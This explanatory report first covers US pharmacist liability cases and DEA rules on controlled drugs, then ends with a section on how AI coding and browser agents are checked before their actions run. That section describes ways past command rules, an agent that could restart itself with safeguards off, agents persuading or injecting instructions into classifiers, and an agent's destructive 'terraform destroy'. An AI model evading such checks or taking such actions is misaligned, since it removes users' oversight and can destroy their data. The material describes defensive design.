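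Corbin called this the majority position among the states, and he was right about a general duty to warn. Courts in Alabama, Massachusetts, Mississippi, Texas and Washington have declined to make pharmacists warn of every side effect. But in several of the decisions he cited, the courts also said that a pharmacist must, or may have to, act on a known danger to the particular patient or an obvious error. Utah's Supreme Court later cited some of the same decisions for these exceptions. Most states that have considered the matter seem to accept both the rule and its exceptions, so the outcome of a case usually depends on whether an exception applies.

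### A known risk to this patient

The leading case on patient-specific risk is *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2002. Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen, and a Wal-Mart pharmacy had this on its computer. In 1993 her doctor prescribed Toradol, a painkiller that people with an aspirin allergy should not take. He knew about her allergies but did not know that they ruled out Toradol. The pharmacy had information about both her allergies and the risk, but it dispensed the drug without a warning. She had a severe allergic reaction within the hour.

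The court held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn either Happel or her doctor. The usual objections didn't apply, because the pharmacist would only have had to pass on what the pharmacy already knew, without diagnosing anything or weighing one treatment against another. One of the pharmacy's pharmacists testified that she made such calls once or twice a month.

A pharmacist satisfies this rule by telling the doctor, even if nobody warns the patient. This is why the Illinois pharmacy in the lithium case won.

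Nevada adopted the same exception in *Klasch*, on facts much more favorable to the pharmacist. Helen Klasch's medical chart read "Sulfa?" because she had once said she might be allergic to sulfa drugs. In 2006 she needed treatment for a urinary infection. Her doctor asked about the allergy, she downplayed it, and at her request he prescribed Bactrim, which contains a sulfa drug. The pharmacy's computer flagged the allergy. An employee phoned Klasch, who reportedly said she had taken Bactrim before without trouble. The pharmacist overrode the flag. Klasch felt itchy later that day and eventually died of a reaction that destroys the skin.

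The pharmacy had done roughly what a good drug use review calls for. The patient's children argued that the call to her did not make the danger clear, and that the pharmacist should have phoned the doctor as well. Parraguirre left both points for trial. A patient who hears "our computer says you're allergic to sulfa" may take it as a question about paperwork, and would probably answer more carefully if she knew the reaction could kill her.

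This exception depends on what the pharmacy knows without investigating. In a passage quoted in *Klasch*, a federal appeals court said that a pharmacy must warn the customer or the doctor about dangers it knows of from the customer's other drugs or illnesses, but "not otherwise." Wal-Mart argued in *Happel* that a duty based on knowledge would lead pharmacies to stop asking about allergies. The Illinois court answered that customers who are asked about allergies rely on the pharmacy to use the answer, and that leaving them unprotected would be worse. The duty still gives pharmacies an incentive not to ask, although the record-keeping duties in drug use review limit that incentive.

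A pharmacy can also take on a duty through its own promises. Karwaki cites a Michigan case in which a pharmacy advertised a computer system that could detect dangerous interactions, then failed to prevent one. The court held that the advertising might have created a duty. But warning about some side effects doesn't necessarily commit a pharmacist to warning about all of them.

### An error plain on the prescription

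Elaine McKee took Plegine, an appetite suppressant, for ten years on her family doctor's prescriptions. She sued the pharmacists for not warning her about long-term use and lost in the Washington Supreme Court. Later courts cite Chief Justice Callow's (1989) opinion in *McKee v. American Home Products Corp* on both sides, because it also states that pharmacists should watch for and correct "patent errors", such as obviously lethal doses, inadequate instructions, known contraindications and incompatible prescriptions. Karwaki calls the court's discussion of duty dicta, meaning remarks the decision didn't depend on, but most courts still follow its reasoning.

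Washington still draws the line there. McConnell, writing for the Drug and Device Law blog, describes a patient who took anti-diarrhoea medicine while on an antibiotic and had to have part of her colon removed. She relied on a state rule requiring pharmacists to counsel patients directly. The pharmacy answered that it had to be alert for clear errors but had no duty to question the doctor's judgement. In 2019 a Washington appeals court held that a pharmacy had no general duty to tell a patient to avoid that combination.

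A pharmacist may notice a plain error, such as an overdose, and still not know what to do. In *Horner v. Spalitto* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1999), a doctor had prescribed the sleeping drug Placidyl at three times the recommended dose, along with diazepam. The pharmacist checked a reference manual, which listed the normal dose of Placidyl as one capsule at bedtime and warned that drugs like diazepam strengthened its effect. He phoned the doctor's office, where someone told him the prescription was "okay" because the patient, Franklin Horner, "needed to be sedated throughout the day." He filled both prescriptions, and six days later Horner was found dead with a nearly toxic amount of Placidyl in his body.

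The Missouri court refused to end the case in the pharmacy's favour. It reasoned that limiting a pharmacist's duty to accurate filling would belittle the profession's training. It also drew on state counselling rules that followed the 1990 federal act, the same material that the Arkansas court later found irrelevant. Comparing *Horner* with the Illinois lithium case shows how much the quality of a phone call can matter. The Illinois pharmacist spoke to the doctor, who promised to monitor the patient. In Missouri, someone in the doctor's office repeated that the order was intended, which didn't establish that the dose was safe.

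Courts are stricter about errors a pharmacist misses on the prescription than about facts missed in a patient's record. To use the first exception, the patient must show that the pharmacist knew of the risk. An error is plain if a competent pharmacist should have noticed it, so failing to notice is no defence. An opinion on the Missouri Courts website concerns a pharmacist for the grocery chain Hy-Vee who approved methotrexate for daily use. He knew that patients take it safely once or perhaps twice a week and that a daily dose can kill. He reviewed the prescription but testified that the difference "didn't click in my mind."

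New York combines the two exceptions in a single test. In *Abrams v. Bute* (2016), a state appeals court considered the case of a patient who died after taking a strong opioid. It held that a pharmacist who fills a prescription exactly as written, without exercising independent judgement, is liable only if the drug is so clearly contraindicated that ordinary prudence calls for some further step. This creates an odd incentive, because a pharmacist who thinks about the prescription and reaches the wrong conclusion may be more exposed to liability than one who never thinks about it.

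Indiana's Supreme Court went further in 1994, holding that a pharmacist may have a duty to stop filling opioid prescriptions for a patient who is using them up much too fast. The patient in that case was using them at about two and a half times the prescribed rate. A pharmacist can see this from the refill record without knowing the diagnosis, so this duty is easier to carry out than a duty to judge whether a first dose is too high.

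### Jensen v. Walgreen

Utah's Supreme Court took up these questions in October 2025, in a case about an override. Steven Jensen had taken oxycodone for years for severe chronic pain. His doctor, Dr. Cosgrave, diagnosed anxiety and depression and prescribed one milligram of clonazepam, a sedative, twice a day. Both drugs can slow breathing, and since 2016 the FDA has required a boxed warning about taking them together.

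Cosgrave knew about the oxycodone. Jensen and his wife were worried about adding another drug and asked specifically about side effects. Cosgrave told them it would be fine. That evening Jensen took the prescription to a Walgreens pharmacy that already had a record of his oxycodone. When the pharmacist entered the new drug, Jensen's insurer sent back a warning of a possible severe interaction. The pharmacist overrode it by hand and filled the prescription without calling Cosgrave. The two sides dispute whether the pharmacist warned Jensen at all. Jensen was dead less than 36 hours later, and the autopsy gave the cause as oxycodone and clonazepam toxicity.

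His wife, parents and estate sued. Walgreens asked for summary judgment under the learned intermediary rule. It relied on a sentence in a 2003 Utah case that pharmacists "are protected from claims if they fill a prescription precisely as directed". The trial judge refused, and Walgreens appealed before trial, with support from the national association of chain drug stores.

Justice Petersen (2025) wrote the opinion in *Jensen v. Walgreen Co* for a unanimous court of five. The 2003 sentence was dicta, and in 2008 the same court had let a patient sue a pharmacy for dispensing a drug that its maker and the FDA had withdrawn from the market. Petersen treats the learned intermediary rule as an exception to a pharmacist's ordinary duty of care. The rule excuses pharmacists only from warning about the general risks of approved drugs. The ordinary duty still applies if the pharmacist knows of a risk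 specific to the patient, if the FDA has not approved the drug, or if the prescription has an obvious error.

The ruling was somewhat wider than the family needed. The trial judge thought there were only two exceptions, for dangerously large amounts and for drugs contraindicated for the patient. The Supreme Court extended the ordinary duty to any known patient-specific risk, so a family in Utah does not have to prove that the two drugs must never be taken together.

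The override was part of the evidence that the pharmacist knew of the risk. Walgreens had records of both drugs, its system displayed the warning, and the pharmacist had to override it to continue. A pharmacist who clicks through dozens of alerts a day may have read none of them properly, but each click makes it harder to deny having seen the risk. A short note of why the combination seemed acceptable would have helped to show that the pharmacist had considered the warning before overriding it, but the study of nine outpatient pharmacies found that pharmacists seldom write one.

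The court did not find Walgreens negligent. At this stage it had to view the evidence in the family's favour, and it sent the case back for further proceedings, where a jury could still decide that a careful pharmacist would have filled the prescription. The court also declined to specify what the pharmacist should have done, leaving that to the standard of care, which is whatever a reasonably prudent pharmacist would do in the same situation. Nevada, by contrast, requires a warning to the patient or a call to the doctor, and a Louisiana court requires pharmacists to check clear errors with the doctor.

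### If the doctor would have confirmed the order

Walgreens also argued that the pharmacist's failure to call Cosgrave could not have caused the death. Cosgrave had testified that, if called, he would have said to fill the prescription exactly as written.

The court rejected this as a reason to end the case. The family had presented evidence that Jensen was worried about side effects and would not have taken the clonazepam if someone had told him it was dangerous. His wife also testified that he would have told her about a warning, because they regularly discussed his medicines. So there was a genuine dispute for a jury to resolve about what he would have done.

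Yeary, also writing for the Drug and Device Law blog, accepts that the pharmacist had a duty but thinks the court got causation wrong. She argues that only the doctor could change or cancel the prescription, and that his answer would have been the same. She calls the family's evidence self-serving hindsight. Jensen had already asked about side effects, accepted the doctor's reassurance and collected the drug, and she sees no reason to think that hearing the same reassurance again would have changed what he did. She notes that testimony like Cosgrave's defeats the claim in lawsuits against drug manufacturers.

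Her best point is that Jensen had asked. A man who trusted his doctor enough to fill the prescription that same evening might well have trusted him over a pharmacist. But the comparison with manufacturers doesn't settle the matter. Only the doctor's reaction matters in those cases because the manufacturer's duty is to warn the doctor, whereas a pharmacist may have to warn the patient, who can decide for himself not to take the tablets. Cosgrave's testimony covers only what would have happened if the pharmacist had phoned the doctor, so it's still unclear what Jensen would have done after a conversation at the counter.

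Cosgrave was also speaking with hindsight. A doctor who admits that a call would have changed his mind comes close to admitting that he prescribed without thinking. "It would be fine" is also a very different message from "these two drugs together can stop your breathing". After hearing the second, a patient might still have taken the clonazepam but waited until someone could watch him, or asked for a lower dose. The court did not discuss these possibilities, and they seem hard for either side to prove.

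The doctor's evidence can vary widely between cases. Happel's doctor testified that he would not have prescribed Toradol if he had known it was unsafe for her, so a call would very probably have prevented the injury. In *Klasch*, Walgreens argued that the doctor already knew of the possible allergy and prescribed Bactrim anyway. The Nevada court left that question open too, partly because Walgreens had barely argued it before the appeal.

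### A block that nobody reports

A pharmacy may also harm a patient by not filling a prescription. In *Correa v. Schoeck*, which the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 2018, a young woman named Yarushka Rivera needed Topamax to control her seizures. Her insurer would not pay until her doctor completed a prior authorization form, and she could not afford the drug. She and her family tried repeatedly to get it from a Walgreens pharmacy. The form was never submitted, and she died after a seizure.

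The drug suited Rivera, but the insurer's rule stopped it for administrative reasons. The court held that the pharmacy had a limited duty to take reasonable steps to notify both Rivera and her doctor each time she tried to fill the prescription. The pharmacy did not have to follow up or make sure that the doctor acted. The learned intermediary rule was no defence, because the doctor could not act on a problem nobody had told him about.

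The duty takes little effort and probably prevents some deaths, but the limit on following up is a weakness. A pharmacist can satisfy the duty by sending a fax that nobody reads, at least until the patient comes back. The patient also can't clear this kind of block alone, since only the doctor can supply the form.

### Dividing the fault

When a doctor writes a dangerous prescription and a pharmacist fills it, both may be negligent. Most states let a jury divide the blame by percentage and assign some of it to the patient. To argue that the patient shares the blame, a defendant would raise a fact like Helen Klasch's assurance that she had taken Bactrim safely.

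Suppose a jury awards a family $1 million and puts 70% of the fault on the doctor and 30% on the pharmacy. In Utah each defendant pays only its own share, so the pharmacy would owe $300,000. Some states instead let the family collect the full amount from either defendant, which matters if the doctor has too little insurance. In a state where the pharmacy had no duty, it would owe nothing, however careless the pharmacist had been.

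The published cases give little guidance on the percentages. The doctors in *Happel* and *Klasch* settled before the appeals, and in *Kowalski* the trial against the doctor was on hold until the ruling on the pharmacy. The doctor would probably bear more of the blame for a choice that needed a diagnosis, and the pharmacist more where only the pharmacy knew the decisive fact. Blame in *Jensen* would be hard to divide, because both men had the same information about the two drugs but only one had just seen a warning.

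### More care, or more calls and refusals

Karwaki argues that courts protect the relationship between patient and doctor at the patient's expense. Pharmacists study medicines for five to seven years, compared with three semesters for a typical doctor, and patients see pharmacists far more often than doctors. She proposes that state legislatures recognise a legal relationship between patient and pharmacist, which could give pharmacists a duty to warn. She also cites a finding that preventable drug injuries in intensive care fell by 66% when pharmacists joined doctors on their rounds. This is good evidence that pharmacists' knowledge is useful, but those pharmacists were advising doctors as they prescribed, so it doesn't show that the threat of a lawsuit would produce the same benefit in a retail pharmacy.

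In *Prescription for Compromise*, Casey opposes a general duty to warn, arguing that it would harm adequate care by pharmacists. A federal court similarly objected that the duty would give a cautious pharmacist every reason to issue warnings that are uninformed, irrelevant or easily misunderstood. The research on alerts supports this worry. Doctors ignore many of their computers' warnings, and patients who hear twenty warnings with every bottle will probably do the same.

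Calls also take time. Pharmacies in St John's made one nine-minute call for every 90 new prescriptions. At that rate, a pharmacy filling 300 a day would spend half an hour on the phone. If fear of liability raised the rate to one in 20, the calls would take more than two hours, and most of the extra ones would presumably concern prescriptions that were fine. A pharmacist could avoid both the call and the risk by refusing to fill the prescription, but the patient would then have to find another pharmacy.

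These objections are much stronger against a general duty than against the exceptions. Happel's pharmacist needed to make one call about one known allergy, and the warning would have been specific and correct. But software can make almost any risk look specific and known. If every alert counts as knowledge, a pharmacy with a crude system has hundreds of duties a day, most of them pointless. *Jensen* avoids that result only if juries accept that a reasonable pharmacist can dismiss a trivial alert without a phone call, though an alert about a boxed-warning interaction with a drug the patient takes every day is not trivial.

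## What a pharmacist must know before filling becomes a drug-law violation

Steven Jensen died after taking oxycodone and clonazepam together. US federal law restricts both as controlled drugs because people misuse and resell them. A pharmacist who fills a prescription for a controlled drug may have to answer to the federal government as well as to the patient's family, and the government doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed.

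The pharmacist's duty comes from *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a 1971 regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations. A doctor may prescribe a controlled drug only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber has the main responsibility for meeting these requirements, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription." An order that doesn't meet them is not legally a prescription, and a pharmacist who knowingly fills it can face penalties along with the doctor.

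A prescription can be invalid even if it is complete and the signature is real. If a licensed doctor sells oxycodone prescriptions to people he has never examined, those prescriptions are all invalid. A doctor who honestly prescribes too much oxycodone to a patient in pain has written a valid prescription, though a pharmacist should still question the dose.

A negligence case depends on how careful the pharmacist was, while a violation of the regulation depends on whether the doctor was really practising medicine and what the pharmacist knew about that. A violation is a crime, often a felony, and the pharmacy can also lose the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registration it needs to dispense controlled drugs.

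### Red flags

Pharmacists don't see the doctor examine the patient, so they must judge the doctor's purpose from indirect signs. A red flag is a sign that a controlled-drug prescription may not be for genuine medical treatment. An expert witness quoted in DEA's *Neumann’s Pharmacy, LLC; Decision and Order* (2025) defined it as "any little alert" that requires the pharmacist to "dig a little deeper" before dispensing.

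Some red flags are also problems that drug use review looks for. One is Jensen's combination of an opioid and a benzodiazepine, the class of sedatives that includes clonazepam. The combination is a red flag because people who misuse drugs often seek it out. An alert about it therefore raises two questions: whether the drugs are safe for this patient, and whether the doctor is treating her at all. A phone call may answer only one of them.

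Other flags concern how patients pay rather than their health. Patients who use insurance for other medicines but not for opioids may be avoiding the insurer's checks for misuse. DEA calls any payment made without insurance a "cash payment", even if the patient uses a credit card. This flag will often be a false alarm for patients of a practice like Accurate Clinic, the Louisiana pain clinic that objected to distance limits, because many of them have no insurance.

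DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026) adds repeated requests for early refills and repeated high doses of commonly abused opioids. It also describes prescriptions from known "pill mills", practices that prescribe without a medical reason.

### What DEA expected pharmacists to do

For decades, DEA held that a pharmacist breaks the rule by filling a prescription that she "knows or has reason to know" lacks a legitimate medical purpose. Before dispensing, she had to resolve any red flag she saw by speaking to the prescriber or the patient, and record the answer on the prescription, in the pharmacy's computer or in a logbook. For a refill, she could rely on an earlier answer if she signed and dated a note that she had consulted it.

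The two experts in the Neumann's case disagreed about how much of this was necessary. DiGi Graham, the government's expert, told the hearing that "if it's not documented, it wasn't done." Julie Akers, the pharmacy's expert, thought a pharmacist could resolve a flag without calling anyone if the patient's refill history, diagnosis codes and type of doctor formed "a clinically appropriate story."

DEA rejected this approach because it allowed pharmacists to guess the reason for a prescription and to invent a justification afterwards. Akers, for example, explained one patient's drugs partly by supposing that the prescriber was a neurosurgeon, but most of the prescriptions in question came from a different doctor, the pharmacy owner's father.

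Written records make such inventions harder, but a missing note doesn't prove that nobody called. A busy pharmacist could easily call and forget to write it down.

### Neumann's Pharmacy

Laura Neumann bought a pharmacy in Tallulah, Louisiana, in 2014. The DEA began investigating after a tip that she was filling prescriptions for herself. It eventually based its case on her own prescription and those of three patients, identified in the records by initials.

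C.E. received hydrocodone, an opioid, and clonazepam in July, October and December 2021. Neumann testified that she had read the diagnosis codes and talked to him. He had shoulder pain, was anxious and was between specialists. She thought his risk of an overdose was low because he received only a few prescriptions. She had not recorded any of these conversations.

J.H.R. received hydrocodone and alprazolam, another benzodiazepine, every month from September 2020 to January 2022. Neumann had called the prescriber about the combination in 2015 and noted his explanation on the backs of the prescriptions, but she wrote nothing on the later ones. J.H.R. also paid for her controlled drugs without insurance. Neumann said J.H.R. had lost her job and her coverage in about March 2021 and had paid for everything herself after that. The payment records showed different methods for controlled and other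 drugs, which DEA took as a sign that she was still insured.

S.W. received diazepam, also a benzodiazepine, six times, along with three medicines containing the sedative butalbital. One of the three also contained codeine, an opioid. The combination was dangerous, the butalbital was duplicated, and S.W. paid without insurance. Neumann said that the prescriber had resolved her concerns about the drugs and that S.W. lived in Britain and so had no American insurance, but she had recorded neither explanation.

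The prescriber Neumann consulted about J.H.R. and S.W. was her father. He had also written the prescription she filled for herself, although Louisiana forbids doctors to prescribe controlled drugs to their children. His reassurance was weak evidence that his own prescriptions were sound, and a more cautious pharmacist might have asked for a second opinion. The judge at DEA's hearing found Neumann "guarded and not forthcoming" and gave her testimony little weight. DEA revoked the pharmacy's registration in January 2025.

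### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

The pharmacy appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. On 13 February 2026, three judges unanimously set the revocation aside. Judge Willett's opinion (2026) in *Neumann's Pharmacy, L.L.C. versus Drug Enforcement Administration* divides the corresponding responsibility into three elements: a pharmacist is liable only if she fills a prescription, the prescription is invalid, and she does so knowingly. Neumann admitted filling the prescriptions, so the dispute was about the other two elements.

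The court first held that a pharmacist violates this regulation only if the prescription was invalid when the doctor issued it. DEA had examined how Neumann dispensed the drugs but had never decided whether her father, or anyone else, had prescribed them outside genuine medical practice. If all the patients needed their drugs, Neumann could have ignored every flag without violating the regulation.

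Second, the court held that filling an invalid prescription violates drug law only if the pharmacist actually knows it is invalid. DEA in effect required her to know only that she was filling it. Willett borrowed the Supreme Court's example of a child who knowingly takes a toy that belongs to his sibling. We assume the child knows whose toy it is. Courts also presume that a word like "knowingly" applies to every element of a crime.

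The government replied that its test was much the same as wilful blindness, the legal doctrine that people can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the truth. The court disagreed, because a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, while someone can have reason to know a fact without ever thinking about it. The judges did not decide whether wilful blindness would be enough to violate the regulation.

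DEA had also relied on a second regulation, which lets pharmacists fill controlled-drug prescriptions only in the usual course of their own professional practice. The agency argued that Neumann had gone outside that practice by falling below Louisiana's standard of care. The University at Buffalo's *Case Law* (2026) notes that DEA drew on the state's rules for drug use review and record-keeping. Under DEA's reading, failing to check properly for drug interactions could be a federal drug offence.

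The court held that poor work alone does not violate the drug law. It traced the phrase to an earlier narcotics law, the Harrison Act, under which a doctor who prescribed in good faith was practising medicine. In the same way, a pharmacist who fills prescriptions in good faith within a genuine pharmacy is practising pharmacy, even if she does it badly. Otherwise, every act of negligence with a controlled drug could be a felony. The ban on prescribing for family didn't support DEA's case either, because it applies to the prescribing doctor, not the pharmacy.

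The court sent the case back to DEA without finding that Neumann had checked the prescriptions properly. DEA may still revoke the registration if it can justify doing so on correct grounds. The revocation statute does not itself require knowledge, and it lets DEA consider the public interest, including other conduct that may threaten public health. A pharmacy could therefore lose its registration for carelessness that violates neither regulation.

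### A split between the courts

In 2008 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld DEA's "reason to know" test in *Medicine Shoppe-Jonesborough*. Hull and Palmer (2026), in *Surprise! Fifth Circuit Rejects DEA's Longstanding Interpretation of a Pharmacist's "Corresponding Responsibility"*, describe the disagreement between the Fifth and Sixth Circuits as a circuit split. A pharmacy in Memphis may now face a stricter test than one a few miles south in Mississippi, which is in the Fifth Circuit. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit also supported the duty to resolve red flags and record how they were resolved.

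The conflict is less firm than it sounds. The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits issued unpublished opinions, which generally don't bind later panels. The Fifth Circuit noted that DEA hadn't asked it to defer to the agency's reading of its own rule, so it didn't decide whether DEA was entitled to deference. A court that did defer could reach a different result.

DEA could also write "reason to know" into the regulation, since Willett expressly left it free to adopt stricter rules by lawful means. The government amended other parts of the same section in June 2026 but had not changed the wording on knowledge by mid-August.

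Goodwin's *Fifth Circuit Adopts Narrow Interpretation of Two Critical DEA Regulations* (2026) suggests that the ruling could also make it harder for the government to win civil cases, including claims that pharmacies billed public insurance for invalid prescriptions. But the government has continued to obtain large settlements. Walmart agreed to pay $50 million in August 2026. CVS agreed to pay $315 million in October (Durkin Richer, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026). Both lawsuits began before the ruling. CVS admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether Walmart was liable.

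### Three standards applied to one prescription

Suppose a doctor sells prescriptions for oxycodone and alprazolam to anyone who pays, without examining the buyers. Four pharmacists each receive one of these prescriptions. Each customer has travelled two hours and pays without insurance. The prescriptions are all invalid, so liability depends on what each pharmacist knew. In the table, the wilful blindness standard also covers actual knowledge.

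| What the pharmacist did before filling it | Actual knowledge | Wilful blindness | Reason to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was rushed and noticed nothing odd | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Ben was fairly sure the doctor was selling prescriptions and avoided calling in case he found out | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Carla called, heard a convincing lie and recorded it | Not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable |
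| Dev called and learned that the doctor examines nobody | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Under an actual-knowledge standard, Ben is safer than Dev because Ben didn't call the doctor. This gives pharmacists a reason not to check, though a weaker one than the table implies, because a jury may infer from obvious red flags that Ben knew the prescription was invalid. A call can also protect an honest pharmacist. In an older case that Willett cites, the Fifth Circuit explained that a doctor's confirmation is evidence that the pharmacist didn't know the prescription was invalid, but not "an insurance policy".

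The doctrine of wilful blindness removes Ben's advantage but not Ana's, since she never suspected anything. An employer could keep its pharmacists in her position by giving them too little time or information. The Justice Department accused Walgreens, which settled in 2025, of refusing to share its data on prescribers with its pharmacists and preventing them from warning one another about problem doctors. In the CVS case, the government alleged that short staffing and performance targets led pharmacists to rush through prescriptions without checking them. If these allegations are true, the companies made their pharmacists less likely to become suspicious enough to be wilfully blind.

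Only the "reason to know" standard gives Ana a legal reason to look harder, but it could also make her a criminal for an oversight. And if the DEA insists on a written record, Carla could lose her protection by forgetting to make a note. A pharmacist who fears this will write more notes and refuse more patients, whether or not she gets better at recognising invalid prescriptions.

The stricter test makes more sense for revoking a pharmacy's registration than for imprisoning a pharmacist. A regulator should be able to stop a pharmacy from dispensing opioids if its staff repeatedly miss obvious warning signs, but prison for the same failure would be excessive. The Fifth Circuit had to interpret a single rule that can lead to either penalty, which is a good reason to read it narrowly. A separate civil rule could require pharmacists to check for those signs without making it a felony to miss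 them.

### Trouble for filling and trouble for refusing

Pharmacies complain that they are punished both for filling controlled-drug prescriptions and for refusing them. In 2024, CVS objected that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice". A definition as broad as "any little alert" supports that objection. A pharmacy that refuses too readily can leave a patient in pain or withdrawal and may face a complaint or a lawsuit.

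The standard may be vague for a pharmacist facing one ambiguous prescription, but that complaint is much weaker when a company has thousands of reports from its own staff. According to DEA, Walmart's pharmacists filed thousands of "refusal-to-fill" forms, many of which warned the company's compliance team about suspect prescribers. The government alleged that the team knew some of these doctors were running pill mills and that the company kept filling their prescriptions anyway. One director wrote that "driving sales and patient awareness" was a better use of managers' time than analysing the forms.

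The forms also show a drawback of making liability depend on actual knowledge. They were useful safety records, but the government could cite them as evidence that Walmart knew, and a company that never collected them would have been harder to accuse. The settlement addresses this by requiring Walmart to run a hotline for reports of suspected illegal dispensing, monitor its pharmacies' dispensing patterns and evaluate suspect prescribers, even where the regulation, as the Fifth Circuit reads it, would not require Walmart to look for problems.

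Louisiana pain doctor Eric Ehlenberger now cites the Neumann's ruling in his letter asking pharmacies to drop their 50-mile limits. The ruling should reassure a local pharmacist who has called him and believes his explanation. It may be less persuasive to CVS, whose settlement requires more safeguards to ensure that it dispenses controlled drugs only when medically appropriate.

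## How checks on agent actions work before execution

CVS and Walmart already had pharmacists to review each prescription, but companies that make AI agents have had to build their own checkers. Some checks only compare a command with a list. Others have a second model read the conversation and judge whether the user would want the action. Most products combine several methods.

### Fixed rules on commands

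The simplest check compares the text of a tool call with a list of patterns. In Claude Code, a rule might allow "npm test", which runs a project's tests, or deny every command that starts with "rm", which deletes files. A rule can also make Claude Code ask the user before it runs a command. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so nothing the model reads or writes can loosen them.

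Rules that match a command's text can fail because the same command can be written in many ways. A rule that asks before "git push", which uploads code to a shared server, doesn't match "git -C folder push", which does the same thing from another folder. An allow rule can also let through a destructive option that its author never thought of (Anthropic).

People also write rules that are far too broad. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows nearly anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written that rule for Codex, the company's coding agent. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

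A sandbox sets fixed limits on what a command can reach, however the command is worded. It might confine the agent to one folder and block internet access. Like an insurer's block on early refills, these limits work reliably because they depend on simple facts, and they apply regardless of why anyone wants the action.

### Checks that a command will do what it is written to do

An agent can choose the right action but write the command incorrectly. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a checker that looks for such errors before a command runs. It checks the grammar with the shell's own parser, looks up whether the named program is installed, and compares each option with the program's help text. The grammar and installation checks never reject a working command, because a command that fails either one can't run. The options check sometimes does, because help texts are incomplete.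 Althoubi therefore has the checker skip the most ambiguous options, and suggests that it warn about other doubtful ones instead of blocking them.

Edits to files can fail with less warning. Suppose an agent reads a file, someone adds a line near the top, and the agent then asks to replace lines 40 to 52. The software overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift caused such edits to corrupt 99.1% of files. To prevent this, the software can require the agent to quote the code it wants to replace. It then searches for the quotation and refuses the edit unless it finds exactly one match.

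These checks take a few thousandths of a second and need no second model. But they only test whether a command is sound as written, much as pharmacy staff check that a prescription is legible and complete. Althoubi notes that they don't judge whether the change is the right one. The "terraform destroy" command that erased DataTalks.Club would have passed, because it was well formed and did what it was written to do.

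### Rules written for one task

A rule can be much stricter if it applies to only one task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Chrome sets such rules for its Gemini agent. For each task, a "gating function" decides which websites are relevant, and the design separates sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. An agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a basket at a grocer's doesn't need to see the user's open bank page, so the browser withholds it. The function must approve any new site before the agent visits it.

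The function never receives web page content, so a malicious page can't cause it to add a site. A separate fixed check allows web addresses the model generates only if they are known public ones, since an invented address can carry private data out. Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

The user can also approve the policy. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older version of that browser agent draws up a plan listing the websites it will use, and it needs new approval to use any others. The newer version makes no plan. It asks about each action or, by default, leaves the review to an automatic check. The older design may be better, because people seem to read plans more carefully than single requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39%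 of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

A list of permitted sites limits where the agent may act but does little to limit what it may do there, so the shopping agent could still order forty melons. Wei and Xiong's proposal to grant permission for specific effects would rule out more of these mistakes.

Another approach is to revise the rules with experience. In *SAFECOEVO*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize most safety systems for staying the same after release. Their system rewrites its permission rules after every task, using the record of what happened and feedback on the result. This should help with recurring mistakes, though it doesn't prevent a mistake the first time it happens.

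### Which actions auto mode reviews

Auto mode, which Anthropic released for Claude Code in March 2026, puts a second model in the user's place at the approval prompt. This model is called the classifier. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers so that the classifier reviews only those that could do real damage:

- **Tier 1** covers tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and commands that the user's own rules allow. These run at once.
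- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run at once, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. These go to the classifier.

When auto mode starts, it suspends the user's broadest rules, such as the one that allows all Python commands. Narrow rules stay in force, so an approved command can still run with a harmful option without the classifier checking it. Users can have the classifier check every shell command, but then they have to wait for each verdict.

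Anthropic has since added exceptions to the tiers. Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even inside the project folder, and the agent asks the user before reading a file outside that folder for the first time. A feature called Code Mode also creates a new gap. The agent writes a small program that makes many tool calls, and the classifier reviews the program once but not each call as it happens.

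### A fast filter and a slower second look

The classifier first answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to block the action if in doubt. Most actions pass this filter and run. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully, and can clear the action. The second review adds little computation because the system reuses most of the work from the first.

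When the filter runs first, the slower stage never examines an action that the filter has passed. It can remove false alarms, but it can't catch anything the filter missed, and it can add misses of its own. At the infusion centre in Guangxi, pharmacists instead rechecked the orders that software had approved. That arrangement finds more errors, but a person or model has to read every order closely.

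### What the classifier gets to read

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose and its tool results from the input.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. An agent might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and a classifier that read this might believe it. People can be persuaded in the same way, as Alexey Grigorev found with "terraform destroy".

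The classifier also doesn't receive tool results, because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions that the classifier might follow. The agent does read these results, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

The classifier got worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's prose and the tool results in its input. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the commands, but it then also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

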